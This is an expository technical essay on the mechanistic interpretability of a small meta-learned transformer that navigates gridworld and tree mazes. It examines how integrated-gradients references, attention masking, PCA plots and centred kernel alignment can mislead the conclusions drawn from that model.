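# Whether interpretability findings in small meta-learned models survive changes in stimuli, width, depth and training data

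## The meta-learned maze model and how it was trained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its behaviour. Researchers record the network's internal activity and interfere with parts of it to work out what it computes. They often train small networks for this purpose, because these take little compute to train and are comparatively easy to analyse. But nobody knows in advance how widely a finding from one small model will generalise. It may hold for any network that learns the same task, or it may depend on that model's size, its training data or the random seed used in training.

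In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to find rewards in mazes it had not encountered before, and then examined how it worked. Their main conclusion is that the model computes useful intermediate results while it takes in its record of past steps, stores them alongside that record, and uses them when it has to move. To test whether other models do the same, their appendix varies the internal width and the number of layers, along with the stimuli and the training data. Judging those comparisons requires fairly detailed knowledge of the baseline model that produced the original findings.

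### Learning in two loops

Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. The average of the three is 14.3 cm. If the biologist also knows that the mean lengths of insect species cluster around 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2 cm, the best guess is lower. Three insects are fairly weak evidence that a species is unusually large, so Bayes' rule gives about 13.8 cm.

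A programmer could write that rule by hand. In meta-learning, a network is instead trained on a great many species. It is given a few lengths from each and predicts the next one, and its weights are adjusted to improve the predictions. This slow adjustment is the outer loop, and it shapes the weights into something close to the Bayesian rule. The weights are then fixed, but the network's predictions for a new species still improve as it receives more insect lengths. This fast learning is the inner loop, and it happens in the network's activity without changing the weights. A network that can do this is a meta-learned model.

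In-context learning is another name for this ability to adapt to a new task from information in the input alone, with the weights fixed. *When Context Sticks* (2026) applies the two-loop description to large language models, which can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. But a language model acquires this ability from a huge, messy body of text, whereas Fang and Rajan chose every task they gave their model.

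In-context reinforcement learning is in-context learning where the task is to act for reward. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C)$, the probability of action $a$ given the present state $s$ and a context $C$, such as the agent's history in this task. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but performance should improve as $C$ fills with relevant experience. The network may improve by running something like a general reinforcement learning procedure on its context. Or, as Moeini and colleagues suggest for some earlier agents, it may only identify which of its training tasks the new one resembles and act as it would have acted there. The two can produce much the same behavior.

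### What a transformer does with its input

A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors, its tokens. In a language model a token stands for a word or a piece of one; in the maze model nearly every token stands for one past step. The network maps each token to an internal vector, whose number of dimensions is the model's width, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The number of layers is its depth. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update that a layer makes, leaving out some normalisation steps:

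$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

$h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. Attention produces $a_i^{l}$, and a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately produces $f_i^{l}$. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use results from earlier ones.

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value, and combines them by a formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

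$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer takes the dot product of each token's query with every token's key to measure how well they match. It divides these scores by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$, turns them into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. A key works rather like an address, and a value like the content stored there. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, and each head can match on something different. Many transformers use causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

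A single number, the seed, fixes the random starting weights and all the other random choices made in training. Two models trained with identical settings but different seeds have different weights.

### Predicting the best move

Fang and Rajan used decision pretraining, a method from Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. It goes as follows. Draw a task at random. Collect a set of steps taken in that task, each recording a state, an action, the next state and the reward; aimless wandering will do. Pick another state, the query state, and look up the best action there, which is easy for the trainer, who knows the whole maze. Then adjust the network so that, given the recorded steps $D$ and the query state, it puts more probability on that best action $a^{*}$. The loss for one example is

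$$-\log M_\theta(a^{*} \mid s_{\text{query}}, D)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the network's distribution over actions. Training minimises its average over a large number of tasks, contexts and query states.

This loss has no term for maps, plans or memory. Reward is just another entry in the recorded steps, not a training signal, so the outer loop is ordinary supervised learning. Any reinforcement learning takes place in the inner loop.

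Lee and colleagues tested the method in a dark 10 by 10 room where the agent earns a reward only while it stands on a hidden goal. They gave the trained model records of random behaviour from rooms whose goals it had not seen in training. With its weights frozen, the model earned an average total reward of 61.5, compared with 1.1 for the recorded behaviour.

In the maze model, each recorded step is one memory token, and a query token gives the state in which the model must now act. (Every token has a query vector in the attention formula, but only one is the query token.) Fang and Rajan put the query token last, whereas Lee and colleagues put theirs first. Under causal attention, putting it first lets every memory token draw on it, so the network can process each memory using the current state. In Fang and Rajan's order, the memory tokens carry no information about where the agent now is.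 Whatever the network computes in them has to serve any query, and everything specific to the current decision has to happen at the last token, within three layers.

This token order makes the model easier to analyze, because it separates what the model computes before the query from what it computes after. It may also affect the conclusion about stored intermediate results, since a model that receives its query first has less need to compute anything in advance. That does not make the finding wrong, but token order is one of the design choices behind it.

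### Two mazes, with new stimuli every time

There are two kinds of maze. The simpler is a gridworld of 5 by 5 states. The other is a binary tree with seven levels, where the number of states doubles at each level, from one at the entrance to 64 dead ends, for a total of 127.

The tree copies a real maze. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse cage to a labyrinth with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and left each mouse alone with it for a night. One dead end held a water spout. All ten thirsty mice found the water in under 2,000 seconds. After about ten rewards, they could navigate to it efficiently, which takes six correct three-way decisions in a row. Mice typically need thousands of trials to master a far simpler decision in the two-choice experiments common in neuroscience.

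The tree leaves less room for error than the grid. Only one move in the tree begins a shortest route to the goal, whereas the grid usually has two, and a wrong turn in the tree adds two steps. A trip between dead ends in opposite halves of the tree takes twelve steps, while no two states on the grid are more than eight steps apart.

In both mazes, the model receives each state as a stimulus code rather than as coordinates. The code is a 10-dimensional vector that represents what the agent senses there. Fang and Rajan drew new codes for every task, and in the baseline, neighbouring states have similar codes. A code that marked the corner of one grid may mark a different place in the next grid or not appear there at all. The weights therefore cannot store a rule such as "turn left at this stimulus", and the model has to infer from its memory tokens which states are adjacent.

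The weights can store whatever all the tasks share. Every gridworld is 5 by 5, and every tree has the same branching. A "new" maze therefore has new stimuli and a new reward location, but its geometry has appeared throughout training. The results below don't show that the model can explore arbitrary environments.

### The baseline model and how Fang and Rajan chose it

The baseline has three layers, each with four attention heads, and a width of 512. In the standard transformer design, three layers of that width hold roughly nine million weights, far fewer than a language model with billions. There are at most 127 states to distinguish, though, so 512 dimensions are enough to give each state its own direction.

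Fang and Rajan trained models from five random seeds at each of two levels of dropout, which silences a random part of the network's activity during training so that the network doesn't depend on any one part. For each task, they analysed only the model that performed best on validation examples, which were kept out of training.

Picking the best run is normal practice and makes sense if the aim is to explain a model that does the task well, but it gives weaker support for claims about how transformers in general solve these mazes. The validation score measures how well a model predicts the right move, and two models can score alike while computing the answer differently. The best run may work the same way internally as the other runs, or it may have scored highest because it works differently.

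### What the trained model can do

In the gridworld, the model came close to the maximum possible return once its context held a single encounter with the reward. Fang and Rajan also tested whether it could take shortcuts, meaning more direct routes than those recorded in its context. It did so in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. A model that only replayed recorded routes could not do this, so the model must either join pieces of different memories or place the remembered states on a grid whose shape is already stored in its weights. Its behaviour alone does not show which. Lee and colleagues had seen something similar in their dark room environment, where a model combined demonstrations of two tasks into a path that solved a third.

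The comparison with Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, helps to place these results. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for each action in each state, and after every step it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state, $\alpha$ the size of the change and $\gamma$ a discount on later reward. If the table starts at zero, the first reward alters only the entry for the step that reached it. Later updates spread its effect backwards through the maze, one step at a time, as the agent passes through those states again or replays its record. The transformer adapted from less experience than this, but Q-learning begins each maze from nothing, while the transformer has practised on mazes of the same shape throughout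 the outer loop. Its advantage shows how much that practice helps, but not what the model does with its memories.

### Why anyone studies such a model

Neuroscientists want to explain how a mouse can learn a route after ten drops of water. It probably doesn't rely on small, gradual updates like those in Q-learning. A meta-learned model learns at a comparable speed, and researchers can record all of its internal signals. Binz and colleagues describe a proposal that the brain has the same two loops, in which slow, dopamine-driven changes to synapses train the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning. Attention suggests another parallel with the brain. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) argues that the hippocampus and neocortex might plausibly divide the work of a key-value memory, though it calls the connection speculative for now.

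The maze model appeals to interpretability researchers because they know the true layout of the maze and the best move in every state. They can therefore compare what they find inside the model with a known answer, which is seldom possible in a language model. They can also retrain the model with one setting changed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cautions that toy transformers may differ from large ones in architecture, learning objective and data as well as size.

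The training method alone does not establish which algorithm a model learns. Lee and colleagues proved that a decision-pretrained model carries out posterior sampling (drawing one hypothesis about the task in proportion to its probability, then acting as if it were true), but the proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, proved that transformers can approximate several standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but not that training finds the weights to do so. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested trained models on bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. In these problems, reordering past experiences must leave a true posterior sampler's action probabilities unchanged. Reordering changed the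 trained models' probabilities, even when their decisions earned nearly as much as a true posterior sampler's.

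## Attribution: which remembered steps influence a decision

The maze model uses a record of past steps to pick a move. Attribution methods score each part of a network's input by how much it influenced a particular output. When Fang and Rajan scored the memory tokens this way, tokens near the agent's present state and near the goal scored high, and those in between scored low. They concluded that the model does not plan a path at decision time. Whether that follows depends on what the scores measure, which is narrower than it first appears.

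### Integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. It can miss an input that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the function's only input gets no credit.

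Their remedy was integrated gradients, the method that Fang and Rajan used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of such methods from 2026, calls it the most widely used member of its family. It adds up gradients on the way from a reference input to the actual one. The score for input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

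$F$ is a single number from the network's output, such as its score for one move. $x$ is the actual input, and $x'$ is a reference input meant to represent the absence of whatever the researcher is studying. (Most papers call $x'$ the baseline, but it is unrelated to the baseline model.) As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the expression in the large brackets moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input, and the integral averages the gradient along that line. The factor in front is the distance input $i$ moves. In the example above, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution score of 1.

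The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. They divide this change in output, from the reference $x'$ to the actual input $x$, among the inputs, so the total depends on the reference.

In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) gives a range of 20 to 1,000 for transformers. Fang and Rajan used 20, the lowest number either paper gives. That may well be enough for a small model, and it is easy to check because, by completeness, the scores should add up to the change in output.

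### The same function with two reference inputs

Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, which averages 0.5 along the way, and the same holds with the two swapped. Each input gets 0.5. (Summing over 20 steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, gives 0.525 instead, so the total is 5% too high.)

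If the reference is (0, 1) instead, only $x_1$ changes, and its gradient is 1 all the way, so it gets a score of 1. The second input gets 0 because its distance from the reference is zero, even though the function still requires both inputs to be 1.

An input that equals its reference value gets a score of exactly zero, however the network uses it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a picture of a blackbird, whose black pixels can get no credit for the network's recognising the bird if the reference image is all black. The same problem appears in *Memory Wrap* (2021), which used a white reference for photographs of house numbers. When the digits were white on a black background, the scores picked out their edges but not their insides.

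The problem also arises inside transformers. *LIG* (2026) scores how much each token contributes to another token's output within a layer. One of its reference inputs is the receiving token itself, so that token's score for its own output is always zero. The method therefore calculates that score separately, using a zero reference.

### Which entries the maze study could credit

A memory token in the maze model has 25 or 26 entries, depending on the maze. Twenty hold the two stimulus codes, one holds the reward, and the other four or five hold the action. Fang and Rajan's reference input is the same context with only the actions set to zero. The stimulus codes and rewards are therefore identical in the reference and actual inputs, so the standard formula assigns them zero attribution. The query token has no action, so it also gets zero, even though the right move depends on where the agent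 is.

Fang and Rajan do not state how they combined the scores of a token's entries into one score, and there seems to be no public code to check. Under the standard formula, this matters little if the model receives actions in the usual format, with a one in the place for the chosen move and zeros elsewhere. A single entry per memory token then differs from the reference, and summing over the token returns that entry's score. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two parts, the distance from the reference and the accumulated gradient. If Fang and Rajan used only the second part, stimulus codes and rewards could also contribute, but the scores would no longer add up to the change in output. Their description of the method does not suggest that they did.

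With its actions removed, a context still shows which states are adjacent and where the reward was, but not which move leads from one state to the next. On the grid, the model could in principle still work out the layout, but not its orientation. The attribution scores therefore measure how the output changes as the context regains the directions of past moves. This is a reasonable question to study, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts making the question explicit as an advantage of using an explicit reference, but it is a different question from which memories the model relied on.

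### The argument against path planning

Fang and Rajan computed the scores over 50 environments and found the pattern described above, with high scores at the two ends of the route and low scores between them. They argue that a model that worked out a path after receiving the query would have to pass through the states between the agent and the goal, so memories of those states should influence its decision. The scores suggest that these memories have little influence.

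This counts against some planners and not others, as a toy case makes clear. Imagine a corridor of four states, A, B, C and D, with the reward at D. The context holds three memories, one for each step to the right, and the agent stands at A. One way to plan is to chain the memories by matching states: A leads to B, B leads to C, C leads to D, so output the move recorded in the first memory. Let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ stand for the pairs of states in the three memories and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ for the actions, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The planner's score for moving right is then

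$$F_{\text{match}} = a_1 c_1 c_2 c_3$$

The later actions do not appear, because the planner has to output only the first move. Another planner might follow the same chain but add up the moves along it, to find the overall direction of the goal:

$$F_{\text{add}} = c_1 c_2 c_3 \, \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3}{3}$$

Both planners need all three memories. The table gives each memory's total integrated gradients score, first using a reference input that is all zeros and then using one in which only the actions are zero.

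| Memory | Matching planner, all zero | Matching planner, actions zero | Adding planner, all zero | Adding planner, actions zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B to C | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C to D | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When only the actions are zeroed, the middle memory receives no credit in the matching planner, even though the planner would fail without that memory. A low score for memories between the query and the goal is therefore what the matching planner would produce, but it is evidence against the adding planner, which uses the direction of every step.

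The simple matching planner doesn't fit the maze results either, because it predicts a low score for the memory next to the goal, where Fang and Rajan found high scores. The actions recorded near the goal affect the model's choice, perhaps because the model uses them to work out where the goal is relative to everything else. That would be a way of navigating without a path, but the scores alone can't establish that the model does this. Neighbouring states also have similar stimulus codes, which may spread some credit from one memory to those around it. The pattern excludes some forms of planning but not planning in general, and the low scores in the middle are the weakest part of this evidence.

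### Attention masking

Attention weights show which memories the query token reads, but not how much each one contributes. A token with a large weight may contribute very little if its value vector is small or points in an unhelpful direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compared raw attention weights with a measure that also accounts for the size and direction of what each token adds. It tested which measure better identified the important tokens by removing tokens from the input and measuring how the model's output changed. The fuller measure did better for every model, dataset and removal rate tested.

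Attention masking is more direct, since it changes the model's computation instead of only observing it. To block attention from one token to another, the researcher sets the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. If a query token's weights on three memories are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. A small drop in performance may therefore come from the change in the other weights.

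Masks allow two kinds of test. In a necessity test, the researcher blocks the query token from reading a group of memories and checks whether the model's choices get worse. In a sufficiency test, the researcher lets the query token read only that group and checks whether the choices stay good. Fang and Rajan ran necessity tests one layer at a time alongside the attribution scores, and in later tests they found that masking in the second layer had an effect. They also ran sufficiency tests and take the outcome as support for their main conclusion about stored intermediate results.

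The query token could plausibly read such results in the second layer. By then each memory token has passed through one layer in which it could take in information from other memories, so it may hold information from several steps rather than the raw record of one.

Masking one layer at a time can miss information that the model needs. If the query token can get the same information in either of two layers, blocking one of them doesn't reduce performance, so the information looks unnecessary. This is less of a concern for long routes. With only three layers, a query token that followed a long route link by link would probably need all of them, so masking any one should reduce performance. A short route might not need all three.

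These masks leave open an indirect route from a memory to the decision. In the corridor, the memory of C to D could attend to the memory of B to C in the first layer and store the fact that B leads to the goal. In the second layer, the query token could attend to that result and to the memory of A to B, and the model would choose to move right. Blocking the query token from the memory of B to C would then have no effect, but deleting that memory from the context would ruin the calculation, because the stored result depends on it.

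Gradients follow both routes, so if the stimulus codes could receive credit, the middle memory in this example would get some even though the query token never reads it directly. But we could not tell from the score whether the model used that memory before or after the query arrived. A mask on the query token addresses the timing, but it does not measure what information passed between the memory tokens beforehand.

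Masking is therefore the better evidence that the model does not plan a path at decision time, because that claim is about what the query token does, and masking interferes with just that. The claim does not rule out earlier planning. Fang and Rajan consider whether memory tokens stitch paths together among themselves, and a model that did this would have done part of its planning in advance. Low attribution for the middle memories could also be evidence against this, but only if the reference input changed the whole memory and not just the action.

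### How much the choice of reference and method matters elsewhere

Transformers have no agreed reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero vector for text, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disagrees for autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time. These models never learned to treat a zero vector as missing information, so their response to one may be arbitrary. The language model in that paper learned to fill in hidden words, so its reference can be the symbol for a hidden word, which appeared constantly in training.

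The maze model has nothing comparable. In training, every memory token came with an action, and only the query token lacked one. The model was therefore never trained on a context full of memories without actions, and some of the change in output along the line may come from that mismatch rather than from the usefulness of the directions.

An average input is a common alternative to a zero reference, but it gives low scores to inputs near the average, as zero does to inputs near zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tried the average state as the reference for a well-known chaotic system of three equations. All three variables scored low near the centre of the system's range, presumably because they were already close to the average there. Another remedy is to compute the scores against many real inputs and average them. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several versions of this, including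 one from particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a zero reference. For the maze model, the references could be contexts from other mazes. These would differ from the actual context in nearly all their stimulus codes, so those codes could receive credit, but the mixtures along the line between two contexts would still be unlike anything in training.

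The choice of attribution method sometimes makes little difference. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) looked for the most important steps in the written reasoning of five language models. It compared the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients with five integration steps and the average token as the baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, all three gave similar results and did better than choosing steps at random. Integrated gradients did slightly better than the other two but needed much more computation.

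Results on other tasks are less reassuring. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, by removing the tokens that each method ranked highest. Several methods did well when the answer depended on one short passage, as in factual recall and reading comprehension. Only the paper's own new method also did well on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. Finding a route through a maze seems more like judging a film review, because the relevant information is spread over many memories.

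*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) found that the choice of attribution method can also determine whether a pattern appears. It studied which earlier words in a story influence language models' predictions and which help match the models' activity to human brain activity. One pattern in the scores disappeared under SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and all the models then looked much alike.

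Two sound attribution methods can disagree on the same function with the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole output of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half the credit. The paper calls preferring one answer "somewhat subjective". This matters in the maze because several memories may be jointly necessary for a decision, and the methods differ in how they divide credit among them.

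Such disagreements are hard to settle by deleting the inputs that each method ranks highest and measuring how far the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods on these tests depends heavily on what the researcher puts in place of the deleted inputs. A tidy pattern is little reassurance by itself, since even untrained networks can yield plausible-looking explanations.

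The maze task at least allows good replacements. To test whether a middle memory matters, a researcher could zero the whole token, shorten the context, or swap in a real step from elsewhere in the same maze. The swap removes the memory's information, both direct and indirect, and still gives the model a context like those it was trained on.

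## Representation: how the model lays out the maze internally

Attribution and masking test which memories affect a move, but they reveal little about what the model computes from those memories. Fang and Rajan therefore recorded the model's representation of each state, an internal vector, and compared the arrangement of these vectors with the maze. They found a grid-like layout in the gridworld and a much coarser one in the tree mazes, and they proposed a different navigation algorithm for each. They used projection onto principal components, kernel alignment, correlation between mazes, and linear decoding. All four methods can detect structure that the model never uses, and kernel alignment can give a high score where there is no spatial structure.

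### Projection onto principal components

Each representation has 512 numbers, too many to plot. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting every state along the first two directions gives the two-dimensional view that preserves the most variation.

In the gridworld, a layout resembling the real grid emerges as the context grows, and it is strongest in the second layer. In the tree mazes, the layout is coarse and has two branches, like the first fork of the maze.

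Models that are not trained to choose a best move can also form maps. In *Building Spatial World Models from Sparse Transitional Episodic Memories*, He, Daigle and Bashivan (2026) gave a transformer a set of unconnected single steps from a room and trained it to fill in the missing part of another step. Its internal vectors formed a map of the room, and the map changed when they added walls.

A simple computation can produce a map-like plot, though. In 2025 Park and colleagues had language models read random walks over a grid of unrelated words, and found that the words' representations came to form the same grid. The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* suggests that this happens because some attention heads copy information from the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour on the grid. Averaged over many visits,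 each word's representation therefore contains a mixture of its neighbours.

Three states in a line, A, B and C, are enough to see the effect. Give them codes $a$, $b$ and $c$ that are all at right angles, so that no two are closer than any others. Now add to each code the average of its neighbours' codes:

$$A' = a + b, \qquad B' = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + c), \qquad C' = c + b$$

$B'$ is exactly halfway between $A'$ and $C'$, so one round of averaging has put the states on a straight line in the right order, without any step we would call planning or map-making.

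The maze model has plenty of opportunity to represent the maze's layout internally. Each memory token holds a pair of neighbouring states from the start, so a query token that attends to memories of its own state also picks up the neighbours' codes. In the baseline, neighbouring states also have similar stimulus codes, so the input already contains some of the layout.

The by-product account also has a problem, because the copying heads are active from the beginning of a walk but the grid appears only after many words, as ICLR Blogposts acknowledges. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two different graphs and found both layouts in the model at once, in separate sets of directions. When they transplanted late-layer activity from one run into another, the model's preference between the graphs shifted almost completely to match the source run.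 They concluded that language models infer the structure and copy local transitions in parallel.

Principal components can also hide features that account for little of the variance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to compute an easy feature and a hard one that had similar roles in its output. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. The tree layout may look coarse for the same reason. The first fork could dominate the plot while the model represents the later forks in directions that vary less.

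### Kernel alignment

Judging plots by eye is unreliable, so Fang and Rajan also scored the match between representations and maze. A kernel here is a table of similarities between every pair of states. For the model, take $K_{ij}$ to be the dot product of the representations of states $i$ and $j$. For the maze, Fang and Rajan used

$$L_{ij} = \gamma^{D_{ij}}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the two states and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Similarity is 1 for a state with itself and shrinks with every step. Centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare neural networks, then measures how well the tables agree:

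$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}, \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T}$$

Here tr (the trace) is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and $n$ is the number of states. Multiplying by $H$ on both sides centres a table, so every row and column sums to zero. The score is much like a correlation between the two centred tables, and rotating all the representations together or scaling them by the same factor does not change it.

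Fang and Rajan used $\gamma = 0.8$ in the gridworld and $\gamma = 0.6$ in the tree mazes because these values gave the highest scores. They doubt that the measure works well in the tree mazes, and a small calculation suggests caution in both environments.

Return to the three states in a line, with $\gamma = 0.8$. Neighbours have similarity 0.8 and the two ends have 0.64. The maze kernel, before and after centring, is

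$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.64 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.64 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad HLH \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.204 & -0.049 & -0.156 \\ -0.049 & 0.098 & -0.049 \\ -0.156 & -0.049 & 0.204 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the model gives the states three codes of length 1, all at right angles. These have no spatial structure, since A is as far from B as from C. Their dot products are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so $K$ is the identity matrix. The top of the fraction is then the sum of the diagonal of $HLH$, about 0.507. Below the line, $\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)$ is 2, and $\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)$ is the sum of the squared entries of $HLH$, about 0.151. The score is

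$$\frac{0.507}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.151}} \approx 0.92$$

The same calculation for other arrangements gives the following scores.

| Arrangement of the three codes | Score |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a line, in the right order | 0.93 |
| All at right angles, with no spatial structure | 0.92 |
| Evenly spaced on a line, in a wrong order | 0.51 |
| A and C in the same place, B elsewhere | 0.38 |

The score nominally ranges from 0 to 1, but it means little unless we know what a model without the structure would score. A perfect map scores less than 0.01 better than no map. The last row shows the lowest score that any three codes can get, unless all three are identical, in which case the score is undefined.

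The structureless codes score well because every state is most similar to itself, both in the model and in the maze. This agreement lies on the diagonal of the two similarity tables and has nothing to do with space. The diagonal makes up a third of the entries with three states but only a twenty-fifth with 25, so its influence falls as states are added. Adding dimensions raises the score. Random codes in a few dimensions overlap by chance, which adds noise off the diagonal and lowers the score. In many dimensions they are almost at right angles, so their similarity table is close to the identity matrix.

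On the full 5 by 5 grid, with $\gamma = 0.8$, codes at right angles to each other score about 0.54. A perfect flat map, which gives each state its two grid coordinates, scores about 0.88. The useful range is therefore much wider than for three states, but a score of 0.5 would still not be evidence of a map in a model of this width.

Orthogonal codes, which have no maze structure, score higher on the tree, at about 0.67, despite its 127 states, because $\gamma$ is smaller. With $\gamma = 0.6$, two dead ends in opposite halves of the tree have a similarity of about 0.002, and most off-diagonal entries of the maze kernel are close to zero. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the kernel becomes the identity matrix and orthogonal codes score a perfect 1. Choosing $\gamma$ to maximise the score can therefore favour a kernel that contains little information about the maze's layout.

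### Finding a floor for the score

Fang and Rajan compare the model's scores with the score of its raw input. Neighbouring stimulus codes are already similar, so this is a sensible way to measure what the model adds, but it does not control for the number of dimensions. On the 5 by 5 grid, random codes with 10 dimensions score roughly 0.3 and those with 512 score roughly 0.5. A network that only made the states more distinct, by spreading 10-dimensional codes over many more dimensions, could therefore raise the score without learning where any state is in the maze.

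Neuroscientists face an acute version of this problem, because they often record thousands of signals for a few hundred stimuli. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random 1,024-by-1,024 table with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The ordinary score rose towards its maximum as the number of columns grew, even though the tables were unrelated. They then compared image-recognition networks with human brain recordings. For one type of recording, shuffling the data so that it no longer matched the images did not lower the score.

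The usual correction removes the diagonal. *MIRCID* (2026), a paper on modelling how drugs work, writes it out. Let $K_0$ and $L_0$ be the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, and define

$$h(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(K_0L_0) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^{T}K_0\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{T}L_0\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^{T}K_0L_0\mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right]$$

The debiased score is $h(K,L)/\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}$. The last two terms in the brackets do the centring, and unrelated representations now score around zero, sometimes below it. The factor $n(n-3)$ is zero for three states, so the correction cannot be used on the example above, but it works for 25 or 127 states.

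With this version, Murphy and colleagues found no alignment for random or shuffled data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) ran a similar check on language models and found that adding noise to the representations raised the ordinary score but not the debiased one. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the correction can also overshoot, giving very low scores to perfectly aligned representations when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. This matters for brain recordings but hardly for the maze model, where researchers can record all 512 dimensions.

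Shuffling gives a baseline for any similarity score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) keep one set of representations fixed, randomly reassign the other set to the wrong items, and recompute the score, typically 200 times. They set the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed to zero and rescale higher scores so that the maximum is still 1. The shuffled representations have the same width and number of items as the real ones, so any inflation these cause affects both scores.

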